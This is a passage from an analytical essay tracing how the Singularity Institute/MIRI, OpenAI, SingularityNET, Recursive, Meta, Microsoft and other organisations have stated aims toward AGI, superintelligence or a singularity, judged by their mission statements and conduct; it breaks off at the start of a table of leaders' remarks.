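Yudkowsky had worked out a method before the Institute existed. He posted *The Plan to Singularity* (Yudkowsky, 1999) to several mailing lists on New Year's Day 2000. In it, he called the plan an "interventionist timeline" and explained that he was describing how to change the future, not predicting it.

A seed AI would start out less intelligent than a person and surpass people through recursive self-improvement. Yudkowsky thought one team could not afford to write such a program from scratch. He wanted volunteers to build an open-source AI architecture called Aicore and a new programming language called Flare. Companies would use these to make and sell tools that helped programmers find bugs and write software more cheaply. This industry would bring in money, ideas and computing power, and the architecture would improve until a seed AI became feasible. The final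 program would run on rented supercomputers.

The target date was 2010, or preferably 2005. These were deadlines rather than the dates Yudkowsky thought most likely. He expected nanotechnology to lead to a war that could kill everyone, so he wanted a superhuman AI to exist first.

The plan shows the kind of reasoning that Bratman associates with intention. Yudkowsky worked backwards from the result to the means, including one or two full-time developers at first and a couple of dozen people later. He also planned for the possibility that American laws would become too inconvenient, in which case the open-source project could move to Australia or, if necessary, China.

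This version of the plan lasted eight months. By September 2000 Yudkowsky had marked large parts of it obsolete, because he now believed that a private research team could write a seed AI without an industry behind it. He had abandoned the open-source strategy, but the goal had not changed. According to Timelines, the Institute began developing Flare in 2001 and cancelled it in 2003. The Institute never produced a seed AI.

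### Why the Singularitarians were in a hurry

Yudkowsky (2000) gave the reasons for the project in a companion text, *The Singularitarian Principles*, which defined a Singularitarian as someone who thinks that creating greater-than-human intelligence is desirable "and who works to that end". An earlier definition covered people who merely promoted the idea that technology would cause a singularity. LessWrong's *Singularitarianism* (2013) credits the word to Mark Plus. In a passage quoted on the Alignment Forum, Yudkowsky later recalled that he had asked Plus for ownership of the word and defined it "to involve activism".

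Others have since used the word "Singularitarian" more loosely. Kurzweil applied it to anyone who understands the singularity and has reflected on what it means for their own life. So a self-described Singularitarian may be working to cause a singularity or only expecting one.

Yudkowsky wanted haste partly because of the amount of suffering in the world. About 150,000 people were dying every day, and he believed that a superintelligence could permanently end death, poverty and cruelty. He also argued that haste was safer, because someone would eventually create either a superweapon or a superintelligence, and a superintelligence could at least have a conscience. He thought that postponing the choice would leave later generations with the same options while people already alive died of old age. Enforcing a delay would also drive the research into secrecy, probably into the hands of rogue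 states or terrorists.

Yudkowsky also argued that earlier thinkers had missed moral arguments that now seem decisive, so people today are probably missing others, which a greater mind might find. He wrote that even if any superintelligence were certain to exterminate humanity, creating something better might still be a goal that everyone could share, though a much less attractive one than utopia. In most of his reasons for seeking the singularity, it is a means of ending misery or avoiding war, but here it comes close to being an end in itself.

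Yudkowsky did not think organisations had aims of their own. He wrote that an organisation of a thousand people has no existence "except as a common delusion distributed across a ...". If he is right, finding an organisation's aims means finding out what its founders wanted. This is unusually easy for the Institute, because one founder wrote its plan, principles and announcement.

### From acceleration to a call for a halt

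In *MIRI 2024 Mission and Strategy Update*, the chief executive, Malo Bourgon, recalled that the founders had wanted smarter-than-human AI as quickly as possible because they assumed that greater intelligence entails greater morality. If that were true, a superintelligence would behave well whatever its makers did, and each year of delay would mean more deaths for no benefit. Yudkowsky came to believe the assumption was completely wrong. Around 2003 the Institute turned to what researchers now call alignment, the problem of giving AI goals that are good for people.

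Texts from the time suggest a more gradual change. The word "Friendly" was already on the early tax forms. In an April 2001 revision of the *Principles*, Yudkowsky admitted that he had once been sure a superintelligence would be highly ethical and that the matter now looked more complicated, but he carried on. In *The Magnitude of His Own Folly*, Yudkowsky (2008) recalled that even after accepting Friendly AI as a consideration, he did not feel that failure was a real possibility.

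In late 2002 he realised that the AI designs he had proposed in 1997, so far as they were coherent, would have led to disaster. He had never been close to running such a program, but he refused to take comfort from that, because he had "proposed and intended to build the gun". He concluded that he had to stop and admit he was not ready to write code, although this would lower his status among researchers trying to build general AI.

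By 2005 the Institute was giving talks on existential risk, meaning threats to humanity's survival or long-term future, but it did not give up the idea of building an AI. Timelines records how the purpose stated on the Institute's tax form changed.

| Years | Purpose on the tax form |
|---|---|
| 2000–2006 | Create a Friendly, self-improving AI |
| 2007–2009 | Develop safe, stable and self-modifying AGI, and foster a research community around it |
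| 2010–2012 | Develop the theory and particulars of safe self-improving AI, foster research on safe AGI, and improve humanity's chances of surviving new technology |
| 2013–2015 | Ensure that smarter-than-human intelligence has a positive impact, and build one "as necessary" |

The 2007 wording still meets the test for step 2, although the Institute had become worried about safety several years earlier. In 2008 it also gave a grant to help start OpenCog, an open-source AGI project led by the Institute's research director, Ben Goertzel. Eleven interns worked on the project that summer. The Institute later put less emphasis on OpenCog, and Goertzel stepped down in 2010.

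In 2011 the Singularity Institute declared that its mission was to ensure that smarter-than-human intelligence "benefits society". Its *Strategic Plan* (2011) lists research on "creating a positive singularity" among its top priorities, but the detailed strategies suggest that this aim differed from the founding one. They cover theoretical research, recruitment, fundraising, better management and an annual conference called the Singularity Summit, and include no project to write a self-improving AI.

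It was still unclear who would use the theory. In *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)* (2012), Holden Karnofsky of the charity evaluator GiveWell noted that the developer of a theory of Friendliness could build the AI directly or pass the theory on to others. GiveWell decided not to recommend the Institute to donors.

The Institute took its present name in January 2013. Yudkowsky has said that "Singularity" had a much narrower meaning when the organisation began and had since acquired "unsavory connotations". The new mission statement was a compromise between Yudkowsky and MIRI's director, Luke Muehlhauser, who wrote in *Friendly AI Research as Effective Altruism* (2013) that he was less confident than Yudkowsky that the organisation should try to build Friendly AI itself. They settled on a general commitment to good outcomes, with building an AI as a last resort.

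MIRI then spent several years on mathematical research, and in 2017 it began pursuing new, engineering-heavy approaches. By 2020 its leaders thought this work had largely failed. After the release of ChatGPT changed public debate about AI, they moved their main effort to policy and communications. MIRI now argues that the only reasonable response to the danger of extinction is to stop AI development altogether until researchers have solved the alignment problem.

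MIRI's staff have drafted a treaty to halt dangerous advances in AI until development can proceed without catastrophic risks (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*). MIRI's *Announcing* (2026) describes the text as an attempt to show that a global halt is possible.

Yudkowsky would once have opposed such a treaty. He thought nanotechnology would inevitably lead to a worldwide war, but in the *Principles* he still rejected a ban on it. He argued that a ban would leave development to rogue states and terrorist groups, and would make it easier to regulate AI as well.

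Bourgon's update says that it would be "an enormous tragedy" if humanity never developed artificial superintelligence. It also reports that Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, then MIRI's president, want people to enhance human intelligence first and leave alignment to the smarter people who result. The Institute's 2004 description had listed brain enhancement as one route to the Singularity, so on that broad definition two of MIRI's leaders still hoped for a singularity in 2024, though by a different route and much later. This hope does not put MIRI at step 1, because its declared purpose is now to prevent extinction and its main project would delay superintelligence.

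### How long a stated aim stays good evidence

The founding texts are excellent evidence of what the Institute wanted in 2001, but a misleading guide to its aims ten years later. According to the discussion in *[Altruist Support] Fix the SIAI's website*, a page on the Institute's site still said that it existed "to accelerate the arrival of the Singularity in order to hasten its human benefits". When a prospective donor called Giles wrote to ask about the sentence, the Institute replied that it was out of date.

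Another participant suggested that the sentence had always meant a good singularity. Someone else replied that speed was part of the original message, because the same page described saving millions of lives by getting there a few years earlier.

If MIRI is right that it changed direction in about 2003, the Institute kept the old wording for at least a year afterwards in its description of itself, about four years on its tax form and longer on its website. The old and new descriptions overlapped, which could be confusing. In May 2004, a month after Nova copied the line about creating the Singularity, *The SIAI Voice by the Singularity Institute* (Emerson, 2004) described the same organisation as "a nonprofit and community for humane AI research".

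Old wording tends to stay in place because replacing it takes effort and leaving it has little effect. Work on an abandoned project tends to stop sooner because it costs money. The Institute cancelled Flare in 2003, while it was still announcing its intention to create the Singularity. An outsider in 2004 would have learned more from the lack of programming work than from the website, although a shortage of funds could also have explained why the work had stopped.

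MIRI's account of its own history also calls for some caution, because people who now warn others against building superintelligence have a reason to describe their early work as a mistake they learned from. The admission is credible, since it is embarrassing and the old documents support it, but dating the change to a single point makes it look neater than it was.

The best way to judge whether an aim is still current is to check the belief it depended on, since no fixed number of years makes an aim expire. The Institute wanted speed largely because its founders thought a superintelligence would be good by nature, and when Yudkowsky stopped believing this, that argument for speed no longer held. An organisation that wanted superintelligence for profit or military power might have continued. When a founding text gives its reasons, a later reader can check whether the people in charge still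 accept them and still fund the work.

### SingularityNET and the Artificial Superintelligence Alliance

Goertzel continued to pursue AGI after leaving the Institute, and in 2017 he co-founded SingularityNET. Its officers say they want to drive towards a beneficial singularity. "Beneficial" limits the kind of singularity they want, but this is still an aim and not just a forecast. That public purpose and the organisation's name make SingularityNET the best recent candidate for step 1, although officers' remarks are weaker evidence than a charter.

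SingularityNET's best-known product is an online marketplace where developers offer AI programs, such as image-recognition tools, and customers pay for them with a cryptocurrency token. The organisation raised about $36 million by selling tokens in December 2017. Its link to a singularity is Goertzel's idea that many specialised programs, able to find and pay one another, might together become more intelligent than any of them alone. Genewein and colleagues describe a similar route to superintelligence through large collectives of AI agents.

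The marketplace is weak evidence of the declared aim, because its owners could be content to make money for years by selling image recognition. OpenCog Hyperon, a successor to software that the Singularity Institute once helped to fund, is stronger evidence. SingularityNET supports it as a framework for AGI, and its programming language lets programs inspect and rewrite themselves. That is close to the old idea of a seed AI, and someone who wanted only a successful marketplace would have little reason to pay for it.

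In 2024 SingularityNET formed the Artificial Superintelligence Alliance with two other blockchain projects: Fetch.ai, which makes software agents, and Ocean Protocol, which runs a data market. The alliance names superintelligence as its goal, as some much larger AI companies now do. The partners' most visible joint action was merging their tokens. Ocean Protocol withdrew in October 2025, and a public dispute over tokens followed.

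The alliance has not built a leading AI model, which is strong evidence against its chances of success but much weaker evidence against its sincerity. Its founders would have a reason to announce a grand goal even if they did not believe in it, because such a goal attracts token buyers. The best test of their sincerity would be how much of the token money goes to Hyperon and similar research, and whether that research continues when token prices fall.

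### Effective accelerationism

Effective accelerationism, or e/acc, is an online movement that began in 2022. That year *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets*, by the pseudonymous writers Beff Jezos and bayeslord, urged readers to trust the process by which technology and markets adapt, and to hasten its end point, the "technocapital singularity". The phrase comes from the British philosopher Nick Land, who used it in the 1990s for a runaway union of technology and capitalism.

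The tenets state an aim, but a movement cannot adopt an aim the way a company can, because it has no board to vote for a plan and no budget to carry it out. People can call themselves accelerationists because they are building AI, dislike regulation or enjoy the jokes.

Some supporters do run organisations. In 2023 *Forbes* identified Beff Jezos as Guillaume Verdon, a physicist who had founded Extropic, a start-up that designs energy-saving chips for AI. The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen, whose firm invests heavily in AI, praised both people who wrote the tenets in a manifesto the same year. These connections show what Verdon and Andreessen believe, but they do not make a technocapital singularity the purpose of either firm, because many people without such beliefs also design efficient chips or invest in AI.

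The tenets make the question harder to settle, because if markets are already moving the world towards a technocapital singularity, almost any profitable investment in technology helps, and a committed accelerationist may behave like an ordinary investor. A firm would stand out only if it gave up returns to speed up the process, for example by funding a self-improving AI that it expected to lose money on. Neither firm is known to have done that.

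### Singularity University

Kurzweil and the entrepreneur Peter Diamandis founded Singularity University in 2008 to teach executives and others about fast-changing technologies. Despite its name, it has no programme to build a superintelligence, and it uses "singularity" to mean the disruption of an industry.

In December 2012, Singularity University acquired the Singularity Summit from the Singularity Institute. The conference had drawn about a thousand people a year. Timelines quotes one supporter, Joshua Fox, who welcomed the sale because he thought the event had always suited the University better than the Institute. The University did not continue the conference in its original form.

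Kurzweil's prediction of a singularity is a founder's forecast and does not change the University's position on the scale. The University could go on selling courses about digital disruption even if AI never progressed beyond its present level. Its teaching may encourage some students to work on advanced AI, but showing that the University aims at a singularity would require evidence that it chooses its students or courses to bring one closer.

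## General AI and superintelligence in published mission statements

Most of the organisations that named the singularity as their purpose were small. The companies that spend the most on AI usually describe their purpose in other terms, such as AGI, superintelligence, or AI that benefits people. A company's commitment depends on what it promises to do as much as on which technology it names. For example, promising to build a superintelligence is very different from promising to make sure that people benefit if one arrives.

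### Two surveys of AGI projects

The Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, an American think tank, made the first systematic attempt to record the aims of AGI projects. *A Survey of Artificial General Intelligence Projects for Ethics, Risk, and Policy* (Baum, 2017) identified 45 active projects. *2020 Survey of Artificial General Intelligence Projects for Ethics, Risk, and Policy* (Fitzgerald, Boddy and Baum, 2020) identified 72, with staff or partners in 37 countries.

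Most of that increase came from better searching. The second survey added the company database Crunchbase and the code-sharing site GitHub. Of the 39 newly listed projects, 24 had already been active in 2017. Fitzgerald and colleagues therefore raised the 2017 figure to 70, which means the field had hardly grown in three years.

Both surveys relied on published material such as papers, project websites and news articles. The researchers sorted each project's written statements about its goals into six categories. A goal meant either what a project wanted to accomplish with its AGI or what it intended to program the AGI to pursue. The 2017 counts below are the revised ones.

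| Category | What the AGI is for | Projects in 2017 | Projects in 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanitarian | Benefiting humanity as a whole | 33 | 38 |
| Intellectualist | Intellectual achievement, including the AGI itself | 28 | 26 |
| Transhumanist | Benefiting advanced biological or mechanical beings, perhaps including the AGI | 3 | 5 |
| Profit | Making money for its builders | 4 | 3 |
| Ecocentric | Benefiting natural ecosystems | 4 | 3 |
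| Animal welfare | Benefiting nonhuman animals | 3 | 3 |
| Unspecified | No clear statement found | 17 | 18 |

The columns add up to more than the number of projects because some projects had several goals. In 2020, 19 of them did.

The researchers counted only explicit statements by a project or its team, and ignored context and anything written by a parent company. A firm that sold software to banks did not count as seeking profit unless it wrote that it wanted to make money. Of the 72 projects in 2020, 45 belonged to for-profit companies, but under this rule only three had profit as a goal, and another three explicitly rejected it. Of the 45 company projects, 26 stated a humanitarian goal.

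Fitzgerald and colleagues warn that more projects probably wanted profit than admitted it. Their data record what Perrow calls official goals well but are a poor guide to what he calls operative goals.

Neither survey had a category for bringing about a singularity. Both recorded what an AGI was for, whereas a singularity is something an AGI might cause. In 2001, the Singularity Institute intended to "implement the Singularity" partly to end death and poverty. A similar survey that year would probably have recorded its goal as humanitarian, perhaps with transhumanist as a second one, and omitted the aim that put it at step 1. Similarly, the 2020 survey lists four goals for SingularityNET, including transhumanism and animal welfare, but not the beneficial singularity that its officers say they want.

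Earlier writers had discussed military advantage and personal benefit for the builders as goals, and the researchers noted that no project stated either. They made no similar remark about a singularity, so we cannot tell from the surveys whether few projects wanted one or the researchers did not count those that did.

In addition to the 72, the 2020 survey lists 39 groups that said they were working on AGI or something close to it but showed little sign of doing so. Most were small companies whose online profiles contained keywords such as "AGI" and "superintelligence". Some may have been working in private. Fitzgerald and colleagues suggest that others used the words to attract attention, which would mean that the term "AGI" was already useful for marketing in 2020.

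In 2020, Fitzgerald and colleagues remarked that "superintelligence" was not a common term among people doing AI research and development. Meta and Microsoft have since named departments after it. Only four AGI projects in 2020 had roughly 50 or more full-time staff. These were OpenAI, DeepMind and two attempts to simulate a brain. Anthropic did not yet exist. The researchers also searched carefully for AGI projects at seven big technology companies, including Alibaba, Amazon and Apple, and found none. Amazon has since created a group with AGI in its name.

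The institute does not appear to have published a third survey. A new one would need different rules. In 2020 the researchers left out groups that worked only on deep learning, the technique behind today's leading models, unless they explicitly said they were trying to build AGI. They did this because there were too many such groups to examine individually, and most had no such ambition. A survey today would also need to distinguish AGI from superintelligence, and to distinguish companies that want to build either from those that want to sell equipment to the builders.

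### How OpenAI's purpose changed

OpenAI has published more statements of purpose than most AI companies. OpenAI (2015) introduced itself as a nonprofit that aimed to "advance digital intelligence" in the way most likely to benefit humanity, without needing to make money. The founders wrote that it was hard to predict when human-level AI might come within reach, but that when it did, the world would need a leading research institution that could put a good outcome for everyone ahead of its own interests. They hoped OpenAI would become one.

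OpenAI's founders forecast human-level AI and planned to be ready for it. They expected to do advanced research, but they did not commit the organisation to building human-level AI.

American nonprofits like OpenAI must describe their mission or main activities on a tax return every year. Willison (2026), in *The evolution of OpenAI’s mission statement*, collected OpenAI's answers from 2016 to 2024 and compared them line by line. The tax authority can use these answers to judge whether an organisation is keeping to its mission and should stay tax-exempt.

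| Tax return | Wording of the mission |
|---|---|
| 2016 | "Advance digital intelligence" to benefit humanity as a whole, help the world build safe AI, and share plans openly with a larger community |
| 2018 | Drops the larger community and the open sharing of plans |
| 2020 | Shortens "humanity as a whole" to "humanity" |
| 2021 | "Build general-purpose artificial intelligence" that benefits humanity, with OpenAI itself developing and deploying safe AI |
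| 2022 | Adds that the AI should "safely" benefit humanity |
| 2024 | "Ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity" |

The 2023 wording was the same as in 2022. The 2024 version is a single sentence that leaves out safety and the promise to be free of financial pressure, which had appeared in every earlier return. Willison pointed out both omissions.

The 2021 change matters more for understanding what OpenAI is trying to create. Its earlier aim was to advance digital intelligence, which a laboratory can do for decades by publishing useful papers without coming near human-level AI. Its new aim was general-purpose AI, which either exists or does not. In the same revision, OpenAI went from wanting to help the world build safe AI to meaning to develop it itself.

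However, the tax returns do not show a steady progression, because OpenAI's 2018 charter already gave its mission as ensuring that AGI benefits all of humanity. The charter defined AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". The tax returns did not adopt this mission until six years later, and in 2021 they switched to the verb "build", which the charter's mission sentence does not use. In 2022, the tax return therefore presented building general-purpose AI as OpenAI's mission, while the charter presented it as one way of carrying the mission out.

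In 2019, OpenAI's leaders created a company that could take money from investors. Brockman and Sutskever explained in *The OpenAI Mission* that the new structure would help to raise capital "as we attempt to build safe AGI and distribute its benefits".

### Building AGI and ensuring that it benefits people

If a rival of OpenAI released a safe AGI next year and everyone shared in the gains, an organisation that existed to build AGI would have been beaten to its goal, but one that existed to ensure that AGI benefits everybody would have achieved its aim and could stop work.

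OpenAI says in its charter that it would consider its mission fulfilled if its work helped others create safe and beneficial AGI. It also made an unusual promise to stop competing with, and start assisting, any careful project that shared its values and came close to building AGI first. The details would be settled case by case, but a typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance that the project would succeed within two years.

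OpenAI's charter commits it to trying to build AGI, although the mission sentence alone does not. A group campaigning for a permanent ban on AGI could adopt that sentence unchanged, because if nobody ever builds AGI, no AGI will fail to benefit humanity. But both of the ways the charter gives for OpenAI to fulfil its mission end with AGI being built. OpenAI also wrote that policy work and safety advocacy would not be enough, and that it had to be at the cutting edge of AI capabilities. People intend the means they choose as well as their ends, so trying to build AGI is one of OpenAI's stated aims.

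The word "ensure" in a mission statement is a poor guide to what an organisation does. The mission in MIRI's tax returns also changed from creating an AI to ensuring a good outcome, and MIRI did retreat from building AI. OpenAI adopted nearly the same verb and later became one of the world's largest AI developers.

No version of OpenAI's stated mission mentions superintelligence or self-improving AI. The charter defines AGI as systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work. AI research is such work, so an AGI might well be able to design its successor, but the charter does not commit OpenAI to using it that way. A laboratory could meet the definition with AI that runs factories and law firms, without going on to build a more advanced system.

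In April 2026 OpenAI published a new set of principles, *Our principles*, under its chief executive's name (Altman, 2026). Altman repeated the company's mission and added the goal of putting "truly general AI" in the hands of as many people as possible. He mentions superintelligence once, warning that a few companies might come to control it and hold power over everyone else. He is discussing who should have access to a superintelligence, and he neither adopts building one as an aim nor rules it out.

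The principles also have no equivalent of the charter's promise to stop competing with a rival and help it. Altman expects periods when OpenAI will need to work with governments, international agencies and other AGI projects to solve serious problems before proceeding further. This is a commitment to pause in some circumstances, but OpenAI, possibly along with others, would decide when the problems were solved well enough. Under the charter, OpenAI was supposed to end its own attempt if a competitor succeeded.

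*OpenAI redefines its mission* (2026), published by the German technology news site heise online, describes a move away from AGI as the ultimate goal and towards present-day questions of power and prosperity. The Decoder, another German outlet, noted that Altman wanted to spread access to AI among users but did not propose a variety of competing suppliers. OpenAI could therefore remain at the centre of a system it called decentralised.

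Both readings are fair, though it would be wrong to conclude that OpenAI had dropped AGI. The mission sentence is the same as in 2018, and OpenAI (2026) opened a public policy agenda with it that June. The principles describe how OpenAI wants to behave while pursuing AGI, and contain much less about AGI itself than the charter did.

### Companies founded to build superintelligence

Ilya Sutskever, the research director named in OpenAI's founding announcement, left in 2024 and started Safe Superintelligence, which describes itself as a laboratory with "one goal and one product: a safe superintelligence". The company intends to advance AI capabilities as fast as possible while making sure safety stays ahead, and it says its business model protects this work from short-term commercial pressure.

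This statement is at step 2 of the five-step scale, which covers organisations that name superintelligence or recursive self-improvement (RSI) as an aim. The company promises to build something, and would fail if a competitor built it first.

How close the promise comes to a singularity depends on the definition. Vinge required little more than minds greater than human ones, so a company that built one would have brought about a singularity in his sense. An intelligence explosion would also require someone to let the superintelligence design better ones, and Safe Superintelligence's statement does not mention self-improvement. The word "safe" might even suggest an aim contrary to a singularity. If it means that people can still understand and correct the system, the company would be trying to build a superintelligence while keeping the ability to follow what happens next.

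Recursive Superintelligence, usually called Recursive, announced itself in May 2026. In its launch statement, quoted in The Decoder's *AI startup Recursive emerges from stealth with $650 million*, the company said that "the fastest path to superintelligence" will be AI that recursively improves itself. It plans to start with AI that improves AI and then apply the same approach to other sciences.

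Two months later, Recursive agreed to rent $410 million worth of cloud computing from Amazon. In the press release, Amazon (2026) describes Recursive as "building recursive self-improving superintelligence to automate knowledge discovery". Recursive's chief executive, Richard Socher, added that if the company could close the loop in which AI writes better AI, it could automate the scientific method.

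According to these sentences, Recursive wants RSI in order to get superintelligence, and superintelligence in order to make discoveries. RSI is the company's chosen means, so the company intends it too, even if someone could argue that only the discoveries are the aim. Recursive would have to change its plan if it found a way to make the same discoveries with AI that could not improve itself.

Tim Rocktäschel, one of Recursive's founders, has come close to describing a singularity. The Decoder reports that he refers to the "information barrier", an idea from the Polish writer Stanisław Lem. This is the point at which knowledge grows so fast that people can no longer keep up with it or fit it together. The barrier sounds much like the singularity, but Recursive wants AI to break through it. Overcoming this obstacle to science is a different aim from leaving people behind, even if it were to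 have that effect.

Clune, another founder, argues in *Why I work on self-improving AI despite the risks* that superintelligence could cure diseases, end poverty and repair the environment, and that these benefits outweigh the danger. He also considers self-improving AI inevitable, so he thinks the best thing he can do is make it as safe as possible. He adds that the same methods can search for an AI system's faults and help correct them.

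Yudkowsky gave the first two of these reasons in 2000, when he wanted the Singularity Institute to hurry. Unlike him, Clune has taken the risks seriously from the start, and he writes that he has lost sleep over them. But even if self-improving AI is coming anyway, a new company with $650 million may bring it sooner, which could leave everyone else less time for safety research. Clune's case therefore depends on Recursive being more careful than the laboratories that would otherwise get there first, by more than enough to make up for any time lost.

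Older companies have also begun to adopt RSI as an aim. *The Next Paradigm of Artificial Intelligence*, from the Tokyo company Sakana AI, announces a laboratory devoted to RSI. Its task is to redesign "the AI development process itself with AI", moving from research led by people to research by autonomous systems that improve themselves. This aim meets the test for step 2, although it belongs to one research group in a company that also does other things.

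### Superintelligence at Meta and Microsoft

Meta and Microsoft are much larger than these start-ups and had huge businesses before either mentioned superintelligence. In a July 2025 letter, *Personal Superintelligence*, Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, wrote that the company had seen glimpses of its AI systems improving themselves and that developing superintelligence was "now in sight". He said Meta's vision was "to bring personal superintelligence to everyone".

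Zuckerberg also wrote that Meta believed in building personal superintelligence and had the resources to build the massive infrastructure it would need, which suggests that "bring" means more than distribution. He contrasted this with unnamed others who, he said, want a centrally directed superintelligence to automate all valuable work while people live on a share of the output. Meta's would belong to individuals, know them well and help them pursue their own goals. They would use it mainly through devices such as glasses that see and hear what the wearer does.

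Microsoft announced a superintelligence team in November 2025. *Towards Humanist Superintelligence* (Suleyman, 2025) set out what the team would build. Mustafa Suleyman, who runs the company's AI division, first defined superintelligence in the usual way, as AI that far exceeds human performance at all tasks. Such a system would probably keep improving itself, and he wrote that nobody he had met could convincingly explain how to keep it under control.

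He then proposed a narrower "humanist superintelligence" that would work on particular problems and "tend towards the domain specific", with limits on its autonomy. His examples were an AI companion for everyone, expert medical diagnosis, and research into cheap clean energy. He wrote that Microsoft was not building a superintelligence "at any cost, with no limits".

Microsoft could not set such a goal earlier because, according to Bloomberg's *Microsoft to Pursue Superintelligence After OpenAI Deal* (2025), it had agreed not to pursue AGI as part of its partnership with OpenAI. A company may therefore first state an aim publicly when a restriction ends, and could have held that aim long before.

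### SoftBank and Alibaba

SoftBank, a Japanese investment group, hopes to profit from artificial superintelligence (ASI) as a supplier. Its 2025 annual report gave the aim of "Becoming the World's No. 1 ASI Platform Provider" (SoftBank, 2025). Masayoshi Son, the company's founder, repeated the ambition a year later in *CEO Message* (Son, 2026). He presented the arrival of AI that far surpasses human intelligence as the next stage of a process already under way.

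SoftBank's formal mission is much older and broader. *Who We Are* (2026) gives it as "Information Revolution—Happiness for Everyone" and describes it as unchanging. A reader could therefore find two aims in the same year's report, one that features superintelligence prominently and one whose wording does not mention it.

SoftBank could become the leading platform provider for superintelligence while other firms created the AI, so this aim does not commit it to building a superintelligence itself. But the position would be worth nothing if superintelligence never came, so a company whose central plan is to lead that market has a reason to help the technology along. Hallam Semiconductor, the imaginary chip maker, had no such reason, because it would have been equally happy to see its chips used for weather forecasts.

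Alibaba, the Chinese online retail and cloud computing company, also has a mission statement that differs from the goal described by its chief executive, Eddie Wu. Its long-standing mission, to make it easy to do business anywhere, does not mention AI. In September 2025, Wu told the company's annual cloud conference that AGI would be only a starting point and that the ultimate goal was a superintelligence able to improve itself. Five years earlier, Fitzgerald and colleagues had found no AGI project at Alibaba.

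Wu's speech presented a company strategy, so it carries more weight than an offhand comment. But the "ultimate goal" could be Alibaba's or that of the whole AI field. The speech mixed predictions about AI's future with plans for Alibaba's own models and data centres, and it is not enough on its own to put the company at step 2.

### The formal purposes of Google DeepMind and Anthropic

Google DeepMind and Anthropic are among the most advanced AI developers, but neither names superintelligence in its formal purpose. DeepMind was long known for the slogan "solve intelligence". After Google merged it with another of its AI groups in 2023, the combined organisation came to describe its mission as building AI responsibly to benefit humanity. Unlike OpenAI's mission, this does not mention AGI.

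Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, a type of company whose charter must name a benefit to society. In 2023 it stated that benefit as the responsible development and maintenance of advanced AI for the long-term good of humanity. The term "advanced AI" has no upper limit, so Anthropic could build a better chatbot, an AGI or a superintelligence without changing its purpose.

Such vagueness is useful to a company that does not know what it will be able to build in ten years, but it also means that the stated purpose cannot show how far the company intends to go. *From AGI to ASI*, a paper by Google DeepMind researchers, describes four routes from AGI to superintelligence, but a paper on how superintelligence might come about is not a decision to build it.

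The table places each organisation by its published words alone. Evidence about its conduct could move it.

| Organisation | Stated aim | Date | Step by its words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe Superintelligence | "One goal and one product: a safe superintelligence" | Company founded in 2024 | 2 |
| Recursive | "Building recursive self-improving superintelligence" | July 2026 | 2, for both superintelligence and RSI |
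| Sakana AI | A laboratory for redesigning "the AI development process itself with AI" | Undated | 2, for one research group |
| Meta | "Bring personal superintelligence to everyone" | July 2025 | 2, if the word has its usual meaning |
| Microsoft | "Humanist Superintelligence" | November 2025 | Doubtful, because the description is narrower than the name |
| SoftBank | To become the "No. 1 Platform Provider" for superintelligence | 2025 and 2026 | Not 2, since it aims to be a supplier |
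| Alibaba | Superintelligence as an "ultimate goal" | September 2025 | Not clearly 2 |
| OpenAI | "Ensure that artificial general intelligence (AGI)" benefits all of humanity | 2018, repeated in 2026 | Not 2, since it names only AGI |
| Google DeepMind | To build AI responsibly to benefit humanity | After 2023 | Not 2 |
| Anthropic | To develop and maintain advanced AI responsibly for humanity's long-term good | 2023 | Not 2 |

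### Whether "superintelligence" is only a label

A sceptic could say that the aims in the upper rows of this table are just fashionable marketing. Companies need to attract investors and scarce researchers, and "superintelligence" sounds more exciting than "software". The 39 groups that advertised AGI work in 2020 with little sign of doing any are a precedent. Meta could call the assistant in its glasses a superintelligence to help sell them, and no regulator would check the claim.

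One way to test this is to replace "superintelligence" with an ordinary phrase, such as "a very good assistant", and see how much of the statement still makes sense. Much of Meta's letter does, because an excellent assistant could help people to be better friends, remember what they care about and talk to them through their glasses. Zuckerberg also presented the vision for Meta Superintelligence Labs in an Instagram video, as Goldman (2025) reported in *Fortune*, and pitching it to the public on Meta's own app looks a lot like product promotion.

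Other parts of the letter would not make sense if "superintelligence" meant only a very good assistant. The letter describes the rest of the decade as decisive for the path of the technology and warns that superintelligence will raise novel safety concerns. Zuckerberg also began with AI systems that improve themselves, which has little to do with glasses. He seems to seriously expect superintelligence and to plan to sell it to consumers. The plan does not make the expectation insincere, because a company that built a superintelligence would presumably want to sell it.

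Suleyman reports that a Microsoft diagnostic system solved 85% of a medical journal's difficult case challenges, whereas doctors solved about 20% at most. He presents this as progress towards "medical superintelligence". The result is impressive, but it covers only one field. If superhuman ability in one field were enough for superintelligence, the chess computer Deep Blue would have qualified in 1997, when it beat the world champion Garry Kasparov. Fitzgerald and colleagues use Deep Blue as their example of narrow AI, the opposite of AGI.

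By most writers' definition, a system limited to medicine is not a superintelligence, so Microsoft's label implies more than its description supports. Microsoft's description is also partly an attempt to avoid the kind of AI that could cause a singularity. Suleyman leaves room for broader systems by using "tend towards" rather than "only", and he hopes to get almost all the benefits of AI from these limited systems. If Microsoft's separate systems for medicine, energy and daily life grew into one system that was better than people at nearly everything, the label would be accurate, but Microsoft would have exceeded its stated limits.

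The sceptic's argument is weakest against the two start-ups. Safe Superintelligence's statement includes no ordinary product that the word "superintelligence" could be promoting. The company has nothing else to sell, so its choice of goal costs it years of possible revenue. Recursive does have AI research to show. Recursive's automated system has beaten previous results on three benchmarks, according to Amazon. One is the NanoGPT Speedrun, in which people had competed for two years to train a small language model as quickly as possible. This is the sort of work that a company trying to automate AI research would do first, though it is a long way from superintelligence.

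Mission statements can also understate a company's ambitions. Someone who compared only these statements would conclude that Microsoft was more interested in superintelligence than OpenAI, Google DeepMind or Anthropic. Those three have reasons to state a modest purpose, because it has to satisfy employees, regulators and the public, many of whom fear superintelligence, and remain true for years. A start-up that urgently needs money has an incentive to state a bolder one. The same ambition could therefore appear as "superintelligence" in one company's launch statement and as "advanced AI" in another's charter.

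## What company leaders say, and whether it is belief or promotion

The mission statements of OpenAI and Google DeepMind do not mention a singularity, but the heads of both companies have told audiences that one is beginning. So has Elon Musk, who founded the AI developer xAI. Most of these remarks describe the present or predict the future, and none commits a company to bringing about a singularity, though people often quote them as proof that the industry is trying to cause one.

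### What the leaders said

| Speaker | Date and setting | Words | Type |
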